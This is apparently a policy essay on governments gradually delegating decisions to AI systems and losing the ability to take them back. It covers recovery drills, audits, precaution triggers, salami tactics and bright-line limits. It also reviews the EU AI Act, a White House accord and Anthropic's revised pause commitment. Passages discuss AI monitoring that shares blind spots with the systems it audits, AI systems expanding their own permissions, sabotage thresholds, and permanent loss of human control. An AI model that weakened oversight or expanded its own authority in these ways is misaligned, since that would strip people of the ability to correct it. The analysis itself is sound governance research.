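Suppose a ministry has delegated ten functions to AI systems. Each function would need 20 trained people to run without AI, and the ministry has only 30, though each of them can work on any function. Every month it holds a drill in which it turns off one system and moves 20 of the 30 people to that function. All ten drills succeed, but the ministry could not take back even two functions at once, which would need 40 people, and taking back all ten would need 200.

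Drills that switch off one AI system at a time can also miss cases where two functions depend on each other's systems. Officials handling tax appeals without their AI may find case files with an AI search system. When the search system is switched off for its own drill, archivists may use the appeals system to identify the files that matter. Each group succeeds because the other group's AI is still running, and neither group could start work if both systems were off.

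Even 12 functions have 4,095 combinations, which is too many to test. Turning off everything at once would show whether people can take back every combination, because people who can do all the work together can normally do any part of it, but a ministry might reasonably fear the harm to the public. Drills on random groups of functions are a compromise. Suppose exactly one pair of the 12 functions cannot be taken back together. Drills on one function at a time will never reveal this. A drill on six functions chosen at random includes the pair about 23% of the time, so five such drills have a 72% chance of finding it and ten have a 92% chance.

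Drills cannot test every part of recovery capacity. An army that fights without AI in an exercise might be defeated if it fought that way against a faster enemy. Officials who gladly give up their AI system for a week, knowing that it will return, might refuse to give it up permanently. A drill passed five years ago is weak evidence about an office where half the staff have since left. But drills also give people practice in the skills they test, so a ministry that runs them often should have more recovery capacity than one that never does.

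Officials who fail a drill because they cannot decide appeals may be able to do so after six months of training, and the ministry should find out before concluding that it has lost the function. A failed drill is useful mainly because it comes while there may still be people who can train them.

### Monitoring that depends on the systems monitored

AI could do all of this work more cheaply than people. It could compile the override rates, choose the cases for a drill, grade the results and write the summary for ministers. Handing over any one of these tasks would be sensible by itself. Sharma and colleagues have already used a Claude model to grade people's conversations with Claude.

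Audits can fail even if no system is deceptive. If the system that decides appeals shares a blind spot with the system that audits them, the audit will miss the bad decisions it causes. A system that selects which incidents reach the auditors also controls the agenda of the audit. The auditors may argue, vote and sign their report as before without seeing the worrying cases.

Using a system from a different company would help with shared faults, but people would still have to judge which system was right when the two disagreed. Some of the monitoring therefore has to work without AI. An authority could pick 300 decisions a year at random from its complete records and have officials judge them from the original papers. If they found no serious fault, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all decisions had one. Even a small office could do this, but it works only while the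 officials can recognise a bad decision, because officials who cannot will find no faults however many the sample contains.

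## Where along the way precaution should begin

An office that can measure its ability to take decisions back must still decide at what level to act. A good trigger for precaution takes effect before the point of no return, depends on something people can observe, and allows most ordinary delegation. The agency that starts with twelve units of recovery capacity is a useful test case because it can still take everything back after six handovers but not after seven.

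| Trigger | Where it stops the agency | What people must know | Effect on ordinary delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any chance of ruin | Before the first handover | Whether the chance is exactly zero | Forbids nearly all of it |
| A step that people could not undo | Before the twelfth | Whether they could reverse the latest step | Allows nearly all of it |
| The next step's expected harm exceeds its benefit | Depends on the values they assign | Probabilities, and a price for ruin | Allows it while the harm looks small |
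| A margin before the earliest plausible limit | After four, if capacity could be 8 to 12 units | The lowest credible estimate of capacity | Allows it up to the margin |
| A floor under recovery capacity | After six | How much capacity is left | Allows it while capacity lasts |
| A limit on speed | Nowhere, though it delays the seventh | The number of handovers a year | Allows it, but slowly |
| A ban on certain kinds of decision | Nowhere, unless its functions are on the list | What kind of decision it is | Allows everything off the list |

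### Any step with a chance of ruin

The strictest rule forbids any step that has some chance of leading to ruin. It rests on Taleb and colleagues' argument that ruin is an infinite harm, so any chance of it makes the expected harm infinite. They apply this even when analysts estimate the chance of ruin at zero, because any uncertainty about that estimate also makes the expected harm infinite.

If ruin counts as an infinite loss, the argument that rules out the first handover also rules out refusing it. A country that keeps AI out of its government may respond more slowly to a new pandemic or fall behind a hostile neighbour, and there is a tiny chance that either would end in ruin. Both options therefore have an infinite expected loss. The argument can't favour the safer one, because a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite loss has the same expected loss as a one-in-two chance.

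Taleb and colleagues avoid paralysis by treating the kinds of risk that the earth has long survived as practically zero. A defender could add that people governed themselves without AI for thousands of years, so refusing AI has a safety record that delegating to it lacks. That record is a fair reason to lean towards refusal, but most of it predates nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century at about one in thirty, which is too high to treat as practically zero.

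One repair is to drop the infinity and rank options by their chance of ruin, using ordinary gains and losses only to break ties. This gives a ranking, but an absurdly strict one, because exact ties are so rare that ordinary gains and losses would hardly ever count. If handing over tax appeals raised the chance of ruin from 1% to 1.0000001%, the authority would have to keep its officials, no matter how many lives it could save with the money.

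Ignoring very small differences would let those benefits count again. But promoters could get round the cut-off by splitting their plans into parts that each fall below it, and a single eccentric expert could get a worthwhile project forbidden by pushing an estimate just above it. Treating ruin as enormously bad but finite avoids these problems, although people then need some idea of how likely ruin is.

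### Steps that people could not undo

A rule that covers only irreversible steps is much easier to apply. Managers can often tell whether a step can be undone, and most handovers can be. But the agency can undo each of the first eleven handovers right after making it, so the rule stops only the twelfth, which is five too late. The rule also blocks some harmless steps, such as shredding duplicate files. It is most useful for single drastic acts, such as destroying the only records of how officials used to decide appeals.

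### Weighing the next step

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the agency would stop when the next handover's expected harm exceeds its benefit. Suppose the agency's starting capacity is equally likely to be 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12 units. It loses the ability to make a full return at the fifth handover if it started with 8 or 9 units, at the sixth if it started with 10 or 11, and at the seventh if it started with 12. The chance of losing that ability is therefore 40% at the fifth handover, 40% at the sixth and 20% at the seventh.

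If each handover saves £1 million and losing full return costs £10 million, the fifth handover has an expected harm of £4 million, so the agency should stop at four. If the loss costs only £2 million, no handover has an expected harm above £800,000, so the agency should hand over everything.

The rule works badly for an agency that has missed its stopping point. The eighth handover can't remove the possibility of full return, because that possibility is already gone. A new director who arrived then and counted only this loss as harm would expect no harm from any further handover.

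For a whole society, the severity of ruin is a bigger problem. Suppose that the limit is equally likely to lie at any of 100 steps and that people would notice crossing it. If the harm of ruin is 50 times the benefit of a step, the expected harm of the next step first exceeds its benefit at the 52nd step, after people have already run a 51% risk of ruin. If the harm is more than 100 times the benefit, even the first step does more expected harm than good. Losing control of civilisation would be far worse than that, so in this model cost-benefit analysis is as strict as the ban on any chance of ruin. It permits delegation only if people have some evidence that the early steps are safe.

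Climate economists have studied hidden thresholds for longer. In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) modelled a policymaker who faces a possible abrupt and irreversible shift in the climate and learns where the threshold lies by watching how the climate responds. The possibility of crossing it raised the optimal carbon tax, by a growing amount over time, and lowered the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. The carbon tax resembles a charge on handovers of control that rises as society gets closer to the danger.

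In Lemoine and Traeger's working paper *Tipping points and ambiguity*, the policymaker's choices affect both how much people lose by crossing the threshold and what the policymaker learns about where it is. In many earlier models, everyone knew in advance whether a policy would cross it.

These models produce an adjustment to policy instead of a ban because crossing the threshold does finite damage and the policymaker can assign probabilities to its location. Nobody has good probabilities for delegation. Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Ambiguous tipping points*, consider people who dislike unknown odds as well as bad odds. This attitude affects the best policy in two ways, because a policy can change the chance of crossing the threshold and can work better or worse before the crossing than after.

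*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) models actions that add to a stock, such as pollution, where passing a tipping point makes a catastrophe more likely. Because people cannot undo their past actions, they have a reason for caution even if they know where the tipping point is. If they don't know, having survived so far is evidence that they haven't reached it. This evidence is less reassuring for delegation, because the harm may appear long after people have passed the limit.

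### The value of being able to go back

Judging each step by its average harm and benefit also ignores what people will learn later. In 1974 Arrow and Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ignoring later learning leads people to make irreversible decisions too readily when better information is coming.

Suppose a tax authority is considering giving all its appeals to an AI system for good. This would save £4 million over the next two years. After that, there is a 70% chance that the system proves reliable and saves another £40 million, and a 30% chance that it proves unreliable and costs £60 million. The average gain, in millions of pounds, is

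4 + 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 14.

If the only alternative were never to hand over the appeals, the authority should go ahead. But suppose that researchers will discover within two years whether the system is reliable. If the authority waits, it can hand over the appeals only if the system proves reliable, for an average gain of 0.7 × 40 = £28 million. Waiting gives up £4 million and avoids an expected loss of £18 million.

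The authority might do even better by handing over the appeals now and keeping enough trained officials to take them back. It would gain £32 million on average, minus the cost of keeping those officials trained. If that cost is below £4 million, this reversible handover is worth more than waiting. The authority can therefore preserve option value without refusing to delegate.

Being able to reverse the handover matters more as the stakes rise. If an unreliable system would cost £600 million instead of £60 million, handing over the appeals permanently would lose £148 million on average. A reversible handover would still gain £32 million before paying the officials, provided they could take over in time.

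### Learning by waiting and learning by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster but might turn out to be very harmful. If it does, some sectors using it will be unable to switch back. People grow more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster. In the paper's numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%.

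The best policy in this model is to start with the sectors where the technology could do least damage and to speed up only once a disaster looks unlikely. In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year, harmful uses cost between one and five times what a sector produces, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it. The paper's formula gives these shares of the economy that should be using the new technology:

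| Years since it became available | If it improves by 2.6% a year | If it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

A technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly if, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the present, so a few years of delay matter less.

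These dates depend heavily on the chance of getting stuck. If it were 5% instead of 50%, the same formula would put full adoption of the slower-growing technology at about 15 years instead of about 43. A society that keeps its ability to go back can therefore delegate much sooner.

Firms left to themselves adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on its use could correct this if the rate were higher in sectors that are more likely to get stuck with the technology and where firms bear less of the damage. They warn that their results depend on their assumptions. For that reason, and because the harm in their example is severe but bounded, the dates don't show how early precaution must begin to avoid ruin.

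Their model assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. This assumption is especially important for delegation. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harm shows up only through use, so people learn nothing by waiting.

Suppose that using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it also does harm worth 4. Using it in the first period loses 0.2 on average. But people learn from full use whether it is harmful, and if they can stop, they will use it in the second period only if it is safe. That adds an average gain of 0.7, or slightly less if they discount the future. Because this gain outweighs the first loss, even a pessimist should adopt the technology quickly if people can stop later.

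If people cannot stop, Gans finds that it can be best to adopt the technology only in part at first. In the tax authority's case, let *x* be the share of offices that hand over their appeals for good during the first two years, and suppose that *x* is also the chance of discovering that an unreliable system is unreliable. If the authority discovers no problem, it hands over the rest. With the original loss of £60 million, the average gain in millions of pounds is

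4*x* + 28 − 18(1 − *x*) − 18*x*² = 10 + 22*x* − 18*x*².

The first term is the early saving, and the second is the average later saving from a reliable system. The third is the expected loss if an unreliable system goes undetected and spreads to every office. The last is the expected loss in offices that are already stuck when the authority discovers the problem. The total is highest, at £16.7 million, when about 61% of offices take part, compared with £14 million if all do and £10 million if none do.

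A reversible handover would still gain £32 million before costs. If the authority can learn only through use, it should therefore pay up to about £15 million to keep enough trained officials, compared with £4 million if it could learn the same thing by waiting. If an unreliable system would cost £600 million, the best irreversible share falls to zero, so the authority should hand over appeals only if it can take them back.

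Delegation involves both kinds of learning. Researchers can study loss of skill and test AI systems while offices wait, but they can't see how an office changes once its staff stop deciding cases until some office tries it. People can, however, run drills at the current level of delegation to find out whether they could take decisions back, so they learn more from a pause that includes such drills than from one spent only waiting.

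### Margins and floors

Environmental policy often stays well short of limits whose exact position is unknown. The planetary boundaries framework, which Johan Rockström and other scientists published in 2009, covers nine kinds of human pressure on the earth and places each boundary at the cautious end of the range of uncertainty. For carbon dioxide, the range was 350 to 550 parts per million, so the boundary was 350. The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a safe minimum standard in 1952, which would keep a species or habitat from declining past the point of recovery. Later versions make an exception where the cost would be intolerable.

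If the agency's starting capacity could be anywhere from 8 to 12 units, it would stop after four handovers under a margin of this kind, because it could still make a full return from there with only 8 units. If it actually had 12, it would have given up two safe handovers. An audit that ruled out anything below 10 units would permit a fifth. Each two-unit increase in the agency's lowest estimate allows one more handover, so it can compare the price of an audit with the savings from the extra handovers.

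Doubt is a reason to keep a wider margin. Taleb and colleagues argue that where ruin is possible, people who are sceptical of a model should take more precautions, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. Someone who distrusts the agency's figures might widen the range to between 6 and 14 units. The average would still be 10, but the agency would have to stop after three handovers instead of four.

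Deciding which estimates are plausible is difficult because someone can always suggest a lower one. In the model where the limit could lie at any of 100 steps, it might lie at the first, so keeping a margin rules out any delegation. People need evidence that they could reverse some level of delegation before a margin can allow any. Successful drills that cover many functions at once would provide some of that evidence.

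A floor under recovery capacity uses this evidence directly. To be able to take back every function, the agency must always have at least as many units of capacity left as it has functions outside. If it starts with twelve units, it stops after six handovers. If it is unsure of its capacity and uses its lowest credible estimate, eight units, it stops after four. In that case the floor and the margin give the same stopping point, but with the floor managers also know what to measure.

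Managers can meet a floor by rebuilding capacity as well as by refusing handovers. Suppose training can create new units, which the original example ruled out. After six handovers the agency has six units left, and a seventh would leave it with five units and seven functions outside. It could still make the seventh if it first trained enough people to add two units. It would have to include that training in the cost of the handover, but some handovers would still be worth making.

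Moon and Boudreaux recommend a different kind of floor: minimum levels of human participation, which would vary with what each area needs to remain legitimate and reversible. They suggest that bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes American guidance on AI risk, could measure who belongs to decision-making groups. A ministry could meet such a minimum and still lack recovery capacity if its board voted on everything but nobody there could do the work.

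A country can also fall below its floor while every office appears to be above its own. If ten agencies each plan to call on the same six retired experts, each plan may look sound, but the experts cannot help all ten at once. A national count therefore has to include each expert only once. Taleb and colleagues recommend barriers that stop a shock from spreading through a system. A country could apply this by having a few regions keep deciding tax appeals without AI, so that their officials could later train those elsewhere.

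### Limits on speed

A limit on the speed of handovers is simple to monitor, but it does not prevent ruin by itself. If the agency is limited to one handover a year instead of one a month, it still loses full return, but in the seventh year instead of the seventh month. The delay helps only if people use it to learn something or to rebuild capacity.

Suppose that training restores one unit of recovery capacity a year, up to the original twelve. An agency that hands over one function a year keeps nearly all of its capacity. One that hands over three a year has handed over nine after three years and has only six units left, too few to take them all back. It would first have to stop delegating and train for another three years. The right pace of delegation therefore depends on how fast training restores recovery capacity.

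*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes a more general case for such limits. In its model, a firm scales up a technology that nobody can later scale back. As the technology grows, everyone gains more if it is good and loses more if it is bad. The firm takes more risk than society would like because it captures too much of the gain or bears too little of the harm. It may also know more than the regulator. Both can learn about the technology by using it and by waiting.

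At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows by then, and forbids the firm to go further. In their model, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule does at least as well for society on average as direct control by the regulator, whatever the firm privately learns and however much it likes risk. The firm may stop short of the limit, but because it is more willing to take risks than society is, society also benefits when it does.

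This kind of speed limit is a cap on the level of delegation, and the cap moves as evidence arrives. The agency's cap could begin at four handovers, rise to five if an audit finds at least 10 units, and to six if it finds 12. Those numbers do not come from the theorem, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

They also consider the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on the largest AI experiments, and judge that it now looks premature. They write that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that continued scaling had taught people a great deal. This argument is reasonable for harms that appear quickly, but it applies much less to a gradual loss of recovery capacity, which could proceed for years without a visible accident.

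By 2026, people were again proposing policies on the pace of AI development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and *How to Pace the US Frontier*, by the AI Futures Project. Slower progress on the most advanced models would give offices more time to train people, but it would not limit how many decisions those offices hand to existing models.

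### Bans on kinds of decision

Another approach is to reserve certain powers for people permanently. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) proposes three limits on AI systems. They would have no authority over decisions that are very hard to reverse, such as using force or shutting down critical infrastructure. They would have no direct control of critical resources, such as weapons, energy controls and computing clusters. They could not expand their own permissions or capabilities faster than a small fixed rate without outside approval.

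These limits are fairly easy to follow and don't restrict most delegation. They would also prevent some individual steps that could cause ruin on their own, so there is a good case for them whatever else people do about gradual delegation.

Shu and Wei list binding adjudication among their examples of irreversible decisions, so they might reserve a final ruling on a very large tax bill for people. But a court or a minister can easily reverse a small fine, so the ban would still allow the tax authority to give every appeal against a small fine to an AI system, even if all its officials then forgot how to decide one.

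Shu and Wei describe much the same drift, in which an organisation automates recommendations, then low-risk actions, then exceptions, while cutting staff and redesigning its other work around the system.

They also offer a theorem that humans keep the most powerful position as long as all three limits hold. Their proof falls short of this because they argue only that the limits put a ceiling on an AI system's power, not that the ceiling stays below the power of human institutions, which could themselves decline. The third limit also doesn't create a ceiling, because even a small permitted rate of self-expansion adds up without end. Shu and Wei acknowledge that nobody has yet calibrated the model against real organisations.

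A ban can also be temporary. Acemoglu and Lensman show that keeping a new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, while letting other sectors use it, can be better than no regulation. A single tax on all sectors might fail because it cannot change the order in which they adopt the technology, and the most dangerous sectors may be the first to adopt it. A government that delegates decisions to AI could similarly keep it out of army command for longer than out of tax appeals.

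### Whether a floor is still restricted to ruin

The most promising trigger for precaution is therefore a minimum level of recovery capacity, with a margin for doubt and separate bans on a few drastic steps. A critic could object that this trigger no longer restricts precaution to ruin, because the handover that takes a society below the minimum may harm nobody. Precaution applies to that handover only because recovery capacity protects people against ruin. Schools, hospitals, seed banks and sewers do too, so the same reasoning would once again extend precaution to almost everything.

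Hospitals and sewers make disasters less likely or less severe. A society whose hospitals have got worse is in more danger, but it can still build better ones. The ability to recover is a different kind of protection, because losing it is part of the definition of ruin. A society that can't recover already meets half of that definition, and any lasting harm to the whole society would meet the other half.

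This defence justifies a floor only for society as a whole. If one agency loses the ability to decide appeals and others could retrain its staff, people may weigh that loss like any other. Some institutions that look unrelated to delegation might qualify for protection. For instance, if a free press were the only way people could learn that they had lost control, losing it would remove part of their ability to recover. Precaution would then cover the press, though not every newspaper that closes.

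There is reason to want a floor on human influence even if AI systems govern well, though the critic might reply that having no way back is then harmless. Below the floor, nobody could correct the systems if they stopped working well, so people's welfare would depend on them working well forever. Kulveit and colleagues would also reject the critic's reply because they count the permanent loss of human influence as a catastrophe in itself.

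The choice is harder when two protections against ruin compete for the same money. Money for keeping officials in practice, for example, could instead pay for vaccines against an engineered pandemic. The floor then cannot take automatic priority, and officials have to ask which use reduces the chance of ruin more. This is a smaller version of Sunstein's objection that precautions carry risks of their own. It is more manageable because officials compare only the few options that bear on ruin, whereas under a broad precautionary principle they would have to consider every risk to health or safety.

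Even a society that has reached its floor can still delegate if it first rebuilds the capacity that the next handover would use up. Precaution rules out an ordinary handover only if people cannot or will not rebuild that capacity. This weakens the argument that precaution restricted to ruin must begin too late or cover too much, which depends on the assumption that extending precaution to ordinary handovers means overriding their costs and benefits.

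## Keeping to a limit once it has been set

A minimum level of recovery capacity protects a society only if officials keep to it even when one more handover would save money and seem harmless. People can weaken a limit in small steps without ever deciding to abolish it, just as they can hand over control gradually.

### Salami tactics

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book on military threats, the economist Thomas Schelling describes parents who tell their child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with feet in the water, which does not yet count as being "in" it. Then the child stands up, starts wading, and goes a little deeper, arguing that it all averages out. Before long the parents are calling to the child not to swim out of sight.

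This is called "salami tactics", a term that goes back at least to the late 1940s. According to *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021), the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to cut off ever larger parts of their own party, like slices of salami.

Schelling explains that the tactic works because nobody responds to breaches below some threshold. A commitment can't cover every detail, and responding to a breach is burdensome. No country starts a war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered over its border. A rival can therefore cross a limit slightly, then call it an accident if anyone objects or take silence as permission to go further.

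Suppose a regulator spends £1 million on each case it brings, and each breach of a limit on delegation does £100,000 of harm. No single breach justifies a case, but fifty breaches do £5 million of harm. If one case would deter all the later breaches, the regulator should bring it early. But the first breach looks trivial, and each later one looks no worse than those the regulator has already let pass.

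Maass finds that salami tactics, in which a state takes what it wants in small steps, appeal more to the state when retaliation would be costly, reversal is unlikely, it can easily act before others respond, and it can calm fears that it will want more. Handing work to AI systems can meet all four conditions. Removing a system interrupts a service, and the staff who used to provide that service may have left. An office can switch a system on in a day, and can truthfully say that it wants to hand over only one function. Nobody has to plan the sequence of steps, so a regulator has no single opponent to deter.

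### Why bright lines hold better

A rule against "excessive" delegation is a standard of judgement, because someone has to decide what is excessive. A rule that AI may decide at most 70% of tax appeals is a bright line, because anyone with the figures can check it. Suppose AI decides 10% of appeals and officials always consider a rise of four percentage points a year moderate. Under the standard, they could approve every increase and AI would be deciding 90% of appeals after twenty years. The sixteenth increase would break the bright-line rule, because it would take AI's share to 74%.

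The people applying a standard can also change. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes a Gandhi who can earn a million dollars for each pill that makes him 1% more murderous. He is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous than he already is, so he takes five pills. He is then comfortable with taking another five, and eventually he is killing everyone in sight. His best option may be to fix a stopping point in advance, as Quinn advised the self-torturer. Officials who trained alongside an AI system might likewise accept a handover that their predecessors would have refused.

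A bright line also gives people a stronger reason to respond to a small breach. Schelling argues that if the United States let the Soviet Union take California, no one would believe it would defend anywhere further east. In the regulator example, ignoring the first breach of a clear line might mean losing the whole limit, worth £5 million, so a £1 million case becomes worth bringing. This works only if people believe that no later line would hold.

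A limit is easier to believe in when it falls at a natural boundary. Schelling thinks the Mississippi would be a slightly more plausible place to stop than anywhere else nearby. A ban on AI in army command has such a boundary, but if the limit is a 70% cap, someone can ask for 71%. People can bargain such a number down even before it takes effect. President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary government access to AI models before their release set a period of up to 30 days. TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order* reports that an early draft had allowed up to 90 days and that technology companies had pushed for 14.

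Even a precise limit needs a clear definition of what it counts. If officials must decide 30% of appeals, an office might let AI write those decisions, have officials sign them, and count them toward the 30%.

When the details of a limit are ambiguous, Schelling's remedy is to respond unpredictably, like someone who cannot afford a complete tripwire and sets an occasional booby trap. Suppose each breach saves a firm £100,000. If the regulator catches one breach in twenty at random and fines the firm £3 million, the average fine per breach is £150,000, so the firm loses money on average by breaking the rule.

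### Why stopping alone achieves little

Competition pressures people to exceed a limit even when everyone understands it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to firms that give AI systems more authority, because the systems will make better and faster decisions. They expect decision-makers throughout society to face similar pressure, and those who resist it to eventually be replaced by those who don't.

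Suppose 100 firms can each make a handover that saves £1 million but does £5 million of harm to their shared ability to take decisions back. If the harm falls equally on all of them, each firm bears only £50,000 from its own handover, so it is £950,000 better off going ahead than refusing, whatever the others do. But if all 100 go ahead, each saves £1 million, bears £5 million of harm, and ends up £4 million worse off. A firm that refuses alone ends up £4.95 million worse off and reduces the total harm by only 1%. States face the same problem when they consider automating their armies.

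Refusing alone can sometimes be useful. A firm that keeps its trained staff may contribute far more than 1%, because it could later teach the others, but only if it survives until they want to learn.

Competition can also weaken the capacity to recover from a handover before the handover happens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and workers have less reason to invest in a skill if they expect AI to replace it soon. A limit that counts only handovers would miss this loss, because an office could stop training successors while its present staff still decided every case.

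They also note that employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards for people, but face few equivalent costs for AI. A government could therefore be encouraging delegation through its tax and labour laws while trying to limit it elsewhere. Firms that profit from AI would also have more money to influence those laws.

### What existing rules count

A rule to limit gradual delegation must be based on a running total of delegation across systems, organisations and years. The main AI rules in Europe and the United States mostly have a narrower scope.

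The European Union's AI Act is binding law that entered into force in 2024, though its obligations take effect in stages. According to TAG24, it requires transparency for high-risk AI systems, and safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models. The Act classifies systems individually, largely by their use, and requires human oversight of the high-risk ones.

Human oversight can prevent or correct bad decisions, but it does not limit how many decisions AI systems make in total. A ministry could have forty high-risk systems, each with a trained person able to switch it off, and still be unable to work if it switched them all off together. Many handovers would also involve systems outside the high-risk category, which the oversight requirement does not cover. The Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, which could supply part of a running total, but a list of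 systems would not show how many decisions each one makes or whether anyone could take those decisions back.

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly tie safeguards to what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to measuring delegation than a simple capability test does. One of its thresholds concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly more likely. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside AI companies and perhaps later in governments.

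That threshold covers reliance only as an opportunity for sabotage. Even without sabotage, a government that relied on perfectly obedient systems could lose the ability to decide for itself. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover all its public models and some internal ones and describe changes since the previous report. These reports add up some risks across models and over time, but only for one company. They are not required to record how many decisions Anthropic's customers have handed over to AI or how many trained staff those customers have kept.

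On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers controls within each company. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for oversight. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

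Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to develop standards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

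An auditor under the accord could find every model working as intended while the people using those models lost the ability to work without them. None of the agreed controls measures total delegation to models across companies or years. Rivals could agree on such a measure at their regular meetings, but no company outside the six, and no other government, has signed the accord.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

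In February 2026 Anthropic changed its promise to stop at a limit, the best-known promise of this kind by an AI company. The limit concerned dangerous capabilities, not delegation, but the case is evidence about whether such promises last.

Anthropic originally committed to a system of safety levels that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept a version of this promise, but a footnote allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund report that in 2023 this exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and that the second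 version of the policy broadened it.

| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Use equally protective interim measures or restrict the model; pause training of comparable or stronger models until security is adequate | No general commitment to pause; report the risk and explain any decision to proceed |
| A rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | Keep to its own plans, and treat stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry |
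| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | No separate rule | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | No separate rule | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |

In the new policy, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into a single year. A later revision made clear that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

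Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help.

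Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had turned out much vaguer than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies did not settle the question, and stronger models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had also done less than the company hoped, and some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible.

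Williams and Freund report another argument for the change. A company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so may force it to pause. Two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. The new policy replaced that threshold with a more demanding one.

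Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was more binding than it was. Some also argue that the original commitment was stronger than its defenders now suggest. Williams and Freund think that dropping the commitment makes the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. Because a pause would have required a sacrifice, it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and could have prompted governments to act. A report in which the company admits to high risk while justifying a release would have less effect. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding similar reports, and that Anthropic will mostly be judging its own progress.

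On balance, though, Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They point out that the change did not lower any safeguard, and they welcome the new reports. But they argue that a company that blames a collective problem should press harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

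The case gives some support to both sides. An earlier trigger did lead to action, as Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025 while still unsure whether its models needed them, and found them manageable. The more demanding commitment to pause did not last long enough to be tested under pressure. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting an outside trust, so the company bound by the limit could also remove it.

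Schelling observes that a commitment is worthless if its maker can cancel it just by saying so. A commitment is hard to cancel when doing so would make people trust the maker's other commitments less. Anthropic did lose some trust this way, but not enough to keep the promise in place. Its experience suggests that triggers set in advance are weakest when they are vague, expensive and controlled by whoever must obey them, though one company's experience with one kind of limit cannot show that such triggers generally fail.

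Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, with some changes tightening it and others loosening it. One revision gave the outside trust power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Another required Anthropic to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

### Permissions that expire

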